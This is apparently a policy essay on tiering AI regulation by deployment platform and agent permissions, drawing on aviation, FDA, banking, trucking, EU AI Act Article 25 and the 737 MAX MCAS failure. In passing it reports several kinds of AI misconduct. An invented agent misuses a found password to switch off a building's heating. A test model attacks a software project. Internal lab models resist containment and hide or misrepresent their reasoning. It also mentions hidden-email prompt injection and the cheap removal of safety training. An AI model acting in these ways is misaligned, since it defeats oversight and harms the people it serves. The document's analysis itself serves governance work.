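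The FDA has a finer method for AI that produces evidence about medicines. Its draft guidance from January 2025 rates a model by how much it contributes to a decision compared with other evidence, and by how serious a wrong decision would be. In one example, a drug has a side effect that can kill, and a model alone decides which patients can go home without monitoring. Both ratings are high, so the company needs strong evidence that the model works. In another example, a model checks how full each vial of a drug is. A wrong dose could be serious, but staff also measure a sample of the vials before release, so the company needs less evidence.

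In the European Commission's power-grid examples, a second check of this kind can take a program out of the high-risk tier. The FDA only reduces the evidence it asks for in response to such a check, which is safer because the company still has to show that the model works.

### Banks: how much depends on the model

On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks should judge a model's *materiality* by its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of a loan portfolio. Models whose purpose is to help a bank meet legal requirements or control its financial risks generally rank as more material.

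A formula that prices $20 billion of mortgages would get much closer scrutiny than the same formula applied to $50 million of car loans. For the car loans, the bank might only list the model, monitor its performance and watch for wider use. For the mortgages, it would test the model's assumptions, compare predictions with results, and have the model challenged by independent experts with enough influence to get it changed. Of the four sectors, banking comes closest to rating systems by where they are deployed, because identical software can get different scrutiny depending on its use.

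The supervisors also ask banks to consider whether several of their own models share data or assumptions that could make them all wrong together.

The guidance has two large gaps. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and it excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or economic theory behind it. The second exclusion would probably apply to a program like Knight's order router, however much damage it could do.

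The guidance isn't enforceable either. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC reports that supervisors also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

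### Trucks: insurance by cargo

FMCSA (2026), the federal agency that regulates trucking companies, lists minimum levels of insurance that have not changed since 1985:

| What the company carries | Minimum cover |
|---|---|
| Ordinary freight, in a fleet with only vehicles under 10,001 pounds | $300,000 |
| Ordinary freight in heavier vehicles | $750,000 |
| Oil and some hazardous materials | $1 million |
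| Passengers, in vehicles with up to 15 seats | $1.5 million |
| Passengers, in vehicles with 16 seats or more | $5 million |
| The most dangerous cargoes, such as bulk explosives | $5 million |

FMCSA sets minimum insurance for freight companies partly to give them another reason to operate safely. A vehicle under 10,001 pounds is normally exempt, but it falls in the top tier and needs $5 million in coverage if it carries certain explosives, poison gases or radioactive materials. Above that weight, size matters much less, and an 80,000-pound tractor-trailer full of furniture needs the same $750,000 as a delivery van.

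Those amounts are low for the harm they are meant to cover. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $13.2 million in its own analyses, almost 18 times the $750,000 minimum for ordinary freight. FMCSA calculates that $750,000 in 1985 would be about $2.2 million in 2024 if adjusted for general inflation, or $3.7 million if adjusted for medical prices.

A 2013 study for FMCSA estimated that fewer than 1% of crashes caused losses above the minimum required insurance. But the Trucking Alliance, a group of freight companies that wants higher minimums, examined 8,692 settlements from 2005 to 2011 and found that 42% of the money would have been above a $750,000 limit. The minimum is enough for a typical crash, but most of the shortfall comes from a few very severe ones. A small company with few assets also has little to lose beyond its policy, so its financial incentive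 to prevent the worst crashes is weak.

FMCSA considered raising the minimums in 2014 but dropped the idea in 2017 for lack of data, and it is not preparing a new rule. The agency explained that many settlements are confidential and that insurers keep their figures private, as quoted in FreightWaves' *FMCSA spotlights trucking’s multi-million dollar insurance gap*. The article also compares the minimum with a $51 million median for very large jury awards, but that median covers companies in all industries.

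The *Fair Compensation for Truck Crash Victims Act* (2026), a bill introduced in Congress in April, would link the insurance minimums to medical inflation. It would also raise the $750,000 minimum to $5 million, according to *Reps. Chuy García, Derek Tran Fight for Stronger Truck Insurance Requirements*, from Rep. García's office. Unless Congress also raised the top minimum, the same insurance requirement would then apply to loads of furniture and explosives.

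### How steep the steps are

| Sector | Lower tier | Top tier | Size of the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1 in 1,000 per flight hour | 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 times | Worst effect on people and the aircraft |
| Medical devices | Class II fee of $24,335 | Class III fee of $540,783 | 22 times | Intended use and risk to patients |
| Bank models | List and monitor | Full validation and independent challenge | No figure | Business that depends on the model |
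| Truck insurance | $750,000 | $5 million | 6.7 times | Type of cargo |

The ratios measure different things, so they can't show that aviation is 150,000 times better regulated than trucking. They do show how differently regulators respond to greater harm. To judge whether a step is the right size, a regulator could set one level of expected harm that it will tolerate and divide it by the harm from a single failure:

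allowed probability = tolerable expected harm ÷ harm per failure

Suppose the tolerable expected loss is $100 a year for each system. A home heating program that could cause a $1 million fire may fail once in 10,000 years. A grid program that could cause a $500 million blackout may fail only once in 5 million years, a limit 500 times stricter because the harm is 500 times greater.

Aviation comes closest to this. The limit for a failure that kills 200 passengers is 100 times stricter than the limit for one that kills a single passenger. But the top class starts at two deaths, so the same limit applies to a business jet carrying four people and an airliner carrying 400. The trucking step is much too small by this measure, since an explosion in a town could easily do more than seven times the harm of an ordinary crash. California's tenfold step in test miles between cars and trucks is not based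 on a calculation of harm either.

A regulator may have good reasons to depart from strict proportion. People often fear one disaster more than many small accidents with the same total loss, which would justify duties that rise faster than the potential harm. Duties that rise more slowly might make sense where those in the top tier are so expensive that companies would keep using an older, more dangerous technology. A regulator who starts from the formula must at least explain any departure from it.

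### A number for acceptable risk

Aviation can use such a formula because its regulators have stated how much risk they accept. *Bounding the Black Box* argues that AI laws substitute paperwork for this decision, requiring risk management and human oversight without saying how often a system may fail. California's SB 53, for example, sets numerical thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe but doesn't set an acceptable probability of one.

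The paper proposes a two-stage test. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ (delta), and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it, ε (epsilon). The authors compare this to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will accept in exchange for getting places faster. The authority can also divide δ into a budget for different conditions. With invented figures, an automatic braking system that may fail once in a million hours could have this budget:

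| Condition | Share of driving time | Failures per hour in that condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 2% | 20 in a million | 0.4 in a million |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 100 in a million | 0.1 in a million |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.4 in a million | 0.4 in a million |
| Total | | | 0.9 in a million |

In the second stage, the developer measures the failure rate without having to look inside the model. For a braking system, the developer would take photographs in which the model correctly detects a pedestrian and make many slightly altered copies of each, for instance by adding glare. A program called RoMA records the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each copy, fits a bell curve to those scores, and estimates how often they would be high enough to cause a mistake. A second program, gRoMA, averages the estimates over many photographs and adds a margin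 for sampling error. The system passes if this total is no higher than δ.

The idea of the first stage is sound. It would force officials to defend a number in public, and a regulator could lower δ as harm potential rises. The second stage works only for fairly loose limits. The paper uses aviation's one in a billion for its braking example but doesn't report a measured result. Its margin comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of photographs needed for 99% confidence is:

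n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × margin²)

A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs. A computer checking a billion per second would take 73 years to get through them. If the limit were 1% and the measured rate 0.5%, about 92,000 photographs would be enough.

The units don't match either. Aviation's limit is per hour, but the test gives a rate per image, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour. If every misread picture counted as a failure, the limit per picture would be about one in 100 trillion. (A real braking system looks at several pictures before it decides, so this is too strict, but a developer would need to show how errors in pictures turn into crashes.)

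RoMA's results so far are also for much coarser estimates. On small aviation networks of 300 neurons, its estimates came within 1% of the exact answer and took minutes instead of hours. In a test of how a language model handled random typing errors, its estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 6% one, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion. The authors acknowledge that random alterations can miss a rare and dangerous weakness, and that the certificate doesn't cover attackers or conditions outside ε.

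One in a billion is also probably the wrong limit for a car. At an average of 30 mph, the US road death rate is roughly one per 3 million hours of driving. A limit hundreds of times lower could block a braking system that would save many lives. The paper calls for public deliberation about such numbers, and copying one from another sector is a poor substitute.

### What sector regulators can and cannot cover

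The FAA can ground an aircraft and the FDA can order a company to recall a dangerous device. Both employ people who know how such products fail. A new AI agency would take years to build the same expertise, and it would still have to work with existing regulators, because a crash investigator has to examine the software and the brakes together.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress rely on existing agencies with expertise in each sector and on industry-led standards, rather than create a new body to make rules for AI. It also wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. In December 2025, the president had already signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

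In a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government left AI oversight to existing regulators. It gave them five principles to apply, including safety and fairness, but no new legal powers. When Labour took office in 2024, it promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In 2025 ministers still held that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use.

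Relying on these regulators leaves some uses without effective oversight. Vehicle and bank regulators don't cover companion chatbots, and a chatbot may not count as a medical device even if lonely people use it as a therapist. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it doesn't approve such products before they go on sale. If Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, these uses could lose what specific rules they have.

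Well-regulated sectors can also have gaps. Bank supervisors have experts and strong powers, yet they left generative AI and agents out of their new guidance. FMCSA has regulated truck insurance for decades without getting the claims data it needs to judge its minimums. Expertise in an industry helps only if the regulator keeps its rules up to date, and FMCSA's record is a reason to index amounts automatically.

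Staffing differs widely too. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2024 that the £10 million the government had offered to build up regulators' AI skills was clearly insufficient. In 2025 the US health department announced cuts of about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, though it said reviewers and inspectors would keep theirs. A government that relies on sector regulators has to pay for people who can read a safety case. Small regulators could share a central team of AI specialists.

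These weaknesses call for a regulator of last resort with the power to rate any platform that no other regulator covers, but they don't justify moving aircraft software to a general AI agency. A last-resort regulator would partly answer Ramzanali and Lenhart's objection to governing AI through laws written for other purposes, while keeping the laws that work.

### Rules for managing risk

A regulator of last resort would face many kinds of systems it knew little about. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025) argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed technical requirements, which they compare to guardrails. They prefer *management-based regulation*, which would suit such a regulator. It requires a company to study its own risks, plan how to control them and keep checking that the plan works. Like a leash, this gives companies some freedom, but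 it protects people only if someone continues to oversee the companies.

There is some evidence that such rules work. In a 2007 study of about 31,000 US factories, Lori Bennear found that those required to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals cut their releases by nearly 30% more than the others. The advantage disappeared after about six years, possibly because the factories had already made the easy improvements.

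Knight Capital, which had reviewed its own trading controls and found them compliant, shows how this approach can fail. A company can write a convincing plan that misses its worst risk, and a regulator without expertise may not notice.

Management-based rules are therefore best for middle tiers and for new uses where nobody yet knows what to measure. In the top tier, a regulator should add limits it can check from outside, such as a cap on trading positions or a maximum stopping distance. Aviation combines both kinds of rule, since DO-178C lets companies choose how they develop software while the FAA sets the allowed failure rates.

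### Military systems

Some of the platforms with the greatest potential for harm are outside all of these tiers. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence. These exclusions depend on who uses the system and why, regardless of its harm potential. Apollo Research gives the example of two military systems, one that transliterates archive documents and one that selects targets. The Act would cover neither. A company that sells the same software to hospitals would still have to follow the Act for those sales.

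Armed forces have their own rules. International humanitarian law applies to an attack whether or not AI helped to plan it, and a 2023 US Defense Department directive required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This is a form of prior approval for a very dangerous platform, but the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon. Independent review has to come from elsewhere in government, such as a legislature's defence committee, whose members can see classified test results that a civilian AI regulator normally can't.

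## Handling models and agents that work across many platforms

A general-purpose model has no single platform to rate for potential harm. Its provider may sell access to thousands of companies and know little about what most of them do with it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* points out that the developer of a model built for one task usually knows the final use and often works on it with the customer, so both can foresee the harm. A company that trains a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses, and courts rarely hold anyone liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen.

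Agents make it even harder to identify the platform. Suppose a property company asks an agent to cut its electricity bill, expecting it to find a cheaper tariff. The agent finds a password for the heating controls in an old e-mail and turns off the heat in a building that looks empty, and the pipes freeze. Nobody had listed the heating controls as part of the deployment, so no rating covered them. If an agent can reach new platforms while it works, the tier it was assigned may be wrong within an hour.

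No single rating can suit a general-purpose model everywhere it runs, which is the most serious objection to platform-based tiers. But a regulator can still rate each deployment separately, as long as the companies involved have the information they need.

### One model in four places

Suppose a model has one fault: it sometimes drops an item from the middle of a long list. Four customers use it.

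A homework app uses the model to set vocabulary tests, so the fault makes a pupil miss one word out of thirty. A worse risk is that the model responds unsuitably to a distressed child. The app's maker knows how old its users are, but the provider has probably dealt with many more conversations with distressed children. The provider can train the model to handle these conversations, and the app's maker can restrict it to schoolwork. The maker needs the provider to share test results for conversations with children and to warn it before changing the model.

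In a clinic, the model summarises patients' records before appointments, and it may leave out a penicillin allergy. The doctors know that this could kill someone, while the provider may not know that a clinic is among its customers. The provider can make omissions rarer, but it is easier for the clinic to copy allergies straight from the record with ordinary software. To judge what else might go missing, the clinic needs to know how often the model leaves things out when it summarises records as long as the clinic's.

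A freight dispatcher uses the model to plan routes, and a low bridge disappears from the list of restrictions. The dispatcher knows the height of every trailer and can have a separate program reject any route under a bridge that is too low. But the dispatcher also gets e-mails from strangers, and an e-mail could contain hidden instructions for the model. The dispatcher needs the provider's results on how well the model resists such instructions, and a log of everything the model does.

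Suppose a grid operator uses the model to sort several hundred alarms during a storm, and it leaves out the one from an overloaded line. The operator's engineers know which towns that line supplies, and they can keep the full list of alarms on a second screen and give the model no control over switches. They can't tell how many other operators use the same model and might miss a similar alarm that night, but the provider can. The engineers need the provider to give them a version that doesn't change without their agreement, access to run their own tests, and prompt notice of faults that other customers find.

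In all four places, the customer knows more about how bad a failure would be, and the provider usually knows more about how often the model fails, so neither can estimate the expected harm alone. Rating the platform still works, since the homework app would be in a low tier and the control room in a high one. But rating platforms doesn't help a warning reach other customers. If the dispatcher discovers the missing bridge in March, the clinic needs to hear about it that month, but the two companies have never heard of each other. Only the provider deals with both, so it should have to pass on the warning, whatever tier each customer is in.

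### How Article 25 moves duties

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company that repurposes a general tool for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

A company can take on a provider's duties without changing the technology. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a firm that sends CVs and a job description to a general-purpose system and gets back a ranked shortlist. The firm has written only some instructions and a little software around the model, but it takes on these duties because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

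The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since the July 2026 amendment, the article has specified that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The clinic and the grid operator need much the same information and access.

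This division of work is sensible because the firm that ranks applicants chose that use and can stop it. But the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Providers already have another reason to say so, since excluding high-risk uses can keep a general assistant out of the high-risk tier. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and thinks it may be hard to overcome. A provider that overcomes it may also avoid having to help a customer who ignores the exclusion.

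If a freight company with 30 employees ignores such an exclusion and uses an assistant to assign work according to each driver's past behaviour, it takes on the full duties of a provider for a model it can't inspect, and it may have no right to the documents. The company caused this problem, and its drivers are not to blame for it.

Another paragraph of Article 25 may fill the gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model or component for it to agree in writing on information and technical access, and it has no such opt-out. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a supplier that has used the earlier opt-out still has duties under this paragraph. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could answer the question.

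### Where Article 25 fails

The article works best when a company decides to build a high-risk product. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often much more complex than the roles in the Act, and change faster.

One problem is gradual use. Schnurr describes an employer that gives all its staff a general assistant. People in the hiring department start by summarising CVs, and some go on to make systematic comparisons of the candidates. At no point does anyone decide to deploy a hiring tool. If the Commission sets the threshold low, a great many ordinary employers could become providers without noticing. If it sets the threshold high, an employer could get the effect of a ranking tool without any of the duties. Schnurr worries more about the low threshold. (CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, counts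 Apple and Microsoft among its members, and they would benefit from a high one.)

Agents cause a second problem because Article 25 depends on a person or company having changed the system's purpose. An agent with access to a company's files might, without being asked, compare job applicants as one step in a larger task, such as planning next year's staffing. Schnurr finds the article poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

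The original provider may also never learn that its system's purpose has changed. The Act doesn't appear to require the company that changes it to tell the original provider, and a provider with many customers can hardly monitor every use. A provider can't warn the clinic about a fault that matters to clinics if it doesn't know the clinic is using its system. Requiring every new provider to send the original one a short notice would add very little work.

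Linked systems are harder to deal with. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program predicts each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that prediction to set alarms on the ward. Suppose patients with a predicted risk above 10% get more sensitive alarms, and an update to the first program corrects one patient's figure from 11% to 9%. The new figure is more accurate, but the patient is as ill as before and now has a less sensitive alarm. The update was in the provider's approved plan, so it is probably not a substantial modification, and nobody has changed the alarm program. Only the hospital could notice the problem, because it connected the two programs, so it should have to test them together after each update.

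American courts face a related difficulty. Under US product liability law, a component's maker is generally liable only if the component was defective, if fitting it into the product made it defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, adapting a model changes the component itself, so nobody can later separate the original from what the customer added. This point is strong for models that customers have retrained. But if a customer uses the provider's model unchanged, and both have kept the version and the log, an investigator can rerun the failed request with and without the customer's instructions.

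### What an agent can touch

The best reply to the objection about agents is to treat an agent's permissions as its platform. The platform is then the accounts, money, code, machines and people it can reach, however its maker markets the agent.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, provide the vocabulary for this. They distinguish three kinds of capability according to a system's affordances, its means of acting on the world:

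- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do with any affordances at all.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with further affordances that it can obtain from where it is.

A model that can use the web has that absolute capability even on a computer with no connection, but it has the contextual capability only once someone connects it. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a website with a calculator.

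A rating should cover everything an agent can reach, including systems nobody granted it access to. Suppose the freight dispatcher gives an assistant only a mailbox and a web browser. The company that issues the drivers' fuel cards sends password-reset links to that mailbox. The assistant could request a link, open it and take over the fuel account, so the rating should include that account. The property company's heating controls would have been in the rating for the same reason. If an agent can instruct a second agent, the rating should also include everything the second agent can reach.

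| What the agent can reach | What to measure | A limit outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | How many people's records it can read or change | A login that opens only the records for one job |
| Money | How much it can spend before a person checks | A daily cap at the bank |
| Code | How many machines run software it can change | A second person's approval before installation |
| Machines | The worst harm the machine could do | A limiter or a physical lock |
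| Other people | How many it can contact, and in whose name | A cap on messages |

The agent can't remove the limits in the last column, so they can lower the rating, as a speed limiter can for a truck. An instruction to leave the fuel account alone is only a safeguard. Such declared limits may not hold. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project.

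Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of every decision that expands a system's affordances, including its release to more people. They want auditing to increase with either affordances or absolute capabilities, which fits a scheme with one trigger for the platform and another for the model or its developer. But a large company may change thousands of permissions in a week, too many to audit individually. Logging them all and auditing only those that raise the tier would be enough.

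If an agent can rent servers, open accounts and start copies of itself, nobody can list everything it might reach, so it should be in the top tier by default. Leicht worries about agents that act for nobody in particular. Someone still owns each account and machine that such an agent uses and can refuse it access, which partly addresses this worry.

### The highest rating sets the tier

Permissions differ in kind, so a regulator needs a rule for combining them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose rating a system on four axes and giving it the highest tier that any of them indicates:

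tier = the highest of (capability, autonomy, consequences in its domain, usage and safety)

Their autonomy axis has five levels. At level 0, a system only responds to prompts. At level 1 it uses tools, with a person confirming each use, and at level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3 it works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier even if it isn't especially capable.

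Taking the highest rating prevents several harmless features from hiding a dangerous one. In an invented example, a freight company's assistant tells customers when their loads will arrive, and it can read the booking system but not change it. The company then lets it edit delivery addresses, because customers often ask for this at night. About 40 loads arrive each night, each worth $100,000, and no staff are there to check. A thief who fooled the assistant with forged emails could redirect all 40, for a loss of $4 million.

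Suppose the regulator puts possible losses of up to $100,000 in Tier 1, losses of up to $10 million in Tier 2 and anything larger in Tier 3.

| Axis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before a person can step in | $20,000 from missed deliveries: Tier 1 | $4 million: Tier 2 |
| Injuries | None likely: Tier 1 | None likely: Tier 1 |
| Personal records within reach | 300 business contacts: Tier 1 | 300 business contacts: Tier 1 |
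| Overall | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |

Averaging the three ratings after the change would give 1.3, which might leave the assistant in Tier 1. The company still uses the same model and has changed only one permission, which probably looked like a minor convenience to the person who granted it. The company could stay in Tier 1 if the booking system itself accepted only one change a night and held the rest for the morning. Autonomy has no separate row because it already affects the first one. The longer the assistant works alone, the more loads a thief can redirect.

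Under this rule, adding an axis can only raise a system's tier. If four independent axes each put 10% of systems in the top tier, about 34% of systems end up there. The rule also ignores combinations. A system with middling ratings on every axis gets the same tier as one with a single middling rating and low ratings on the rest, although Toh and Jain hold that autonomy multiplies the consequences of a failure. Estimating one figure for the worst plausible loss, as in the first row, handles combinations better than rating the causes separately.

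Including capability as an axis is a bigger problem for deployment rules. Toh and Jain designed their tiers to decide who may have access to a model, so it makes sense that they included capability. But if capability also determined a deployer's duties, a homework app built on a frontier model would be in the same tier as a control room that used the same model. It would be better to base the provider's duties on capability, and to apply the highest-rating rule only to the axes that describe the deployment.

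### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone run a copy that the developer can't monitor, correct or withdraw. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computation. A test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about versions that other people make from it.

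Platform rules still cover many of these copies. When a clinic downloads a model, its regulator can still require the same checks. Ansari finds that retraining removes the controls built into a model, but controls on the platform can survive. The bank's daily cap works just as well on an agent with no safety training. A downloaded model may even be safer for some deployers. A grid operator can run it without an internet connection, and a clinic can keep patients' records in the building. Neither has to worry that the provider will suddenly replace the model.

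Getting information from the developer is harder. Article 25 exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models, from the written agreement between supplier and provider. A developer whose model has a million downloads can't negotiate with everyone who builds a high-risk system on it. Publishing the documentation with the model would give deployers most of what they need, and the EU could accept this as enough.

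That leaves people who use a downloaded model privately to run scams or plan an attack. They have no deployer above them and use no platform that anyone inspects. Regulators can act at the places such people eventually need, such as banks or laboratory suppliers, but their last chance to act on the model itself is before it is published. Toh and Jain would bar all public downloads of frontier models and give vetted organisations supervised access. They acknowledge that this concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that developers in some countries will publish anyway.

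*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* offers a reasonable test for restrictions of this kind. The test allows rules based on a model's technical properties only if rules about its use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and the restriction's benefits outweigh its harm. Restricting a model that gives real help with a biological weapon could well meet all three conditions. A ban on one that writes slightly better scam e-mails would have difficulty meeting the third, because clinics and grid operators would also lose access to the model.

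### Use inside AI companies

AI companies also use unreleased models internally, where the platform is AI research itself. An internal agent may write the code that trains the next model, choose its data, start experiments on thousands of chips, or help run the programs that monitor other agents. A mistake or deliberate sabotage could carry over into a later model and from there into every product built on it. Such an agent would belong in the top tier if rated by its permissions.

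*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources. According to the sources, many employees of the two companies no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and the most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

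The article relies on anonymous sources and includes no test results, so it can't establish how dangerous the models are. But it is good evidence of what staff believe, and neither company denied it in its published reply. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

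Staff are also debating whether to limit future frontier models to internal use. This might protect the public from misuse, but it would leave the least controllable models working on the platform where they could affect their successors.

Current law covers internal use only in part. The EU AI Act's preamble exempts a company that uses its own general-purpose model for purely internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. According to Schnurr, this exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk, so it wouldn't cover a frontier model. But the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that an agent working on its next model qualifies. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include AI research either. It is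 also unclear how the Act would apply to a model that an American company never supplies to anyone in Europe.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice requires a provider to assign four jobs within the company: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The people who do these jobs must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Dividing responsibility this way matters more when a company uses its own model internally, because the provider is also the deployer and no customer will complain. Its weakness is that all four groups work for the same company management.

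California's SB 53 is more direct because it requires large developers to send the state summaries on internal use, every three months by default. But officials don't see an agent's permissions in addition to the company's summary, and neither the EU nor California requires anyone outside the company to approve an internal agent's access.

A developer trigger could close much of this gap, since it would apply whether or not the company released anything. The company would keep a record of what its internal agents can reach and show it to an outside evaluator. Most entries would need no approval. The evaluator would review a change in advance only if it let an agent alter the training of a later model, switch off monitoring or copy model weights outside the company. Sharkey and colleagues would start oversight even earlier, because a model can have dangerous affordances during training, such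 as unrestricted internet access or full control of a computing cluster. The evaluator would still depend on the company to keep an honest record, so staff who report a false one would need legal protection.

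## Checking the tiers and moving systems between them

A record of what a system can reach protects people only if someone checks it against the system's tier and changes the tier when the two no longer match. Rating schemes tend to fail in four ways, each with a sign officials can look for.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| A system's rating is too low | Serious harm or near misses in a low tier |
| Companies design products to fit under a line | Many more products just below the line than just above it |
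| The regulator neglects the lowest tier | No inspections and no reports, although the number of systems is growing |
| A rating is out of date | The system has more reach, speed or users than its file records |

Some low ratings will be honest mistakes, given how much trouble informed people had with the EU's categories. In the case investigators have studied most closely, a manufacturer rated its software too low and kept the rating after making it more powerful.

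### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor reported too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate it.

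In 2012 Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. At the time, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. After tests with pilots in a simulator, Boeing rated this failure "major", two classes below catastrophic. The FAA allows major failures to happen 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, only the top two classes required a detailed search for the faults that could cause the failure, so the rating meant Boeing didn't have to do one.

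In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit there to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original, but its hazard rating stayed at "major".

The higher limit made safety depend much more on the pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes an assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so under the old limit it would have stopped by itself after 2.2 seconds. With the new limit, it would have moved the stabilizer 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and it could continue for another five if the pilots didn't respond.

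The limit also applied to each command, not to the total. If the pilots moved the stabilizer back and the sensor reading was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. If they had undone only part of the first movement, the second added to what remained.

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The pilots countered each command until the last few, which they only partly reversed. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the plane's other sensor. The pilots appear to have cut power to the stabilizer's motor while the aircraft was still badly out of balance, then restored it. MCAS acted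 again, and all 157 people on board died.

### The step Boeing missed

Boeing reviewed the rating in 2016, but official accounts differ on what it tested. Boeing told investigators that pilots tried the larger movement at low speed in a simulator and that it counted as only a minor failure. Boeing kept the overall rating at major because the high-speed case was worse and had hardly changed. The NTSB also records a new simulator evaluation, but KNKT concludes that Boeing simulated only the 0.6-degree movement and never the full 2.5 degrees.

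The accounts agree on a more important omission, which is that Boeing's tests moved the stabilizer directly and didn't simulate the faulty sensor. In the real flights, the bad reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. KNKT found that Boeing hadn't considered repeated activation either. Once MCAS had more power, Boeing should have retested the assumptions behind the rating, from the faulty sensor to the pilots' response.

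The FAA would have found this hard to notice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't added the low-speed expansion of MCAS to some of the documents it gave the FAA, and that it had split the description of MCAS across several documents.

The reviewers also questioned a calculation for less common flight conditions, where Boeing rated an MCAS failure "hazardous". Boeing multiplied the chance of a failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so MCAS could fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit for hazardous failures of one in 10 million hours. The reviewers thought Boeing had taken the 1-in-1,000 figure from guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

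If Boeing had left the pilots' response out of the rating, as dam regulators leave out safeguards, the failure would have been rated catastrophic, and the FAA's rule against single faults with catastrophic effects would have prohibited relying on one sensor. But aviation ratings can't leave pilots out altogether, because almost any control fault would be catastrophic if nobody were flying the aircraft. A reasonable compromise is to count the human response only after testing it with ordinary crews, realistic alarms and no advance warning.

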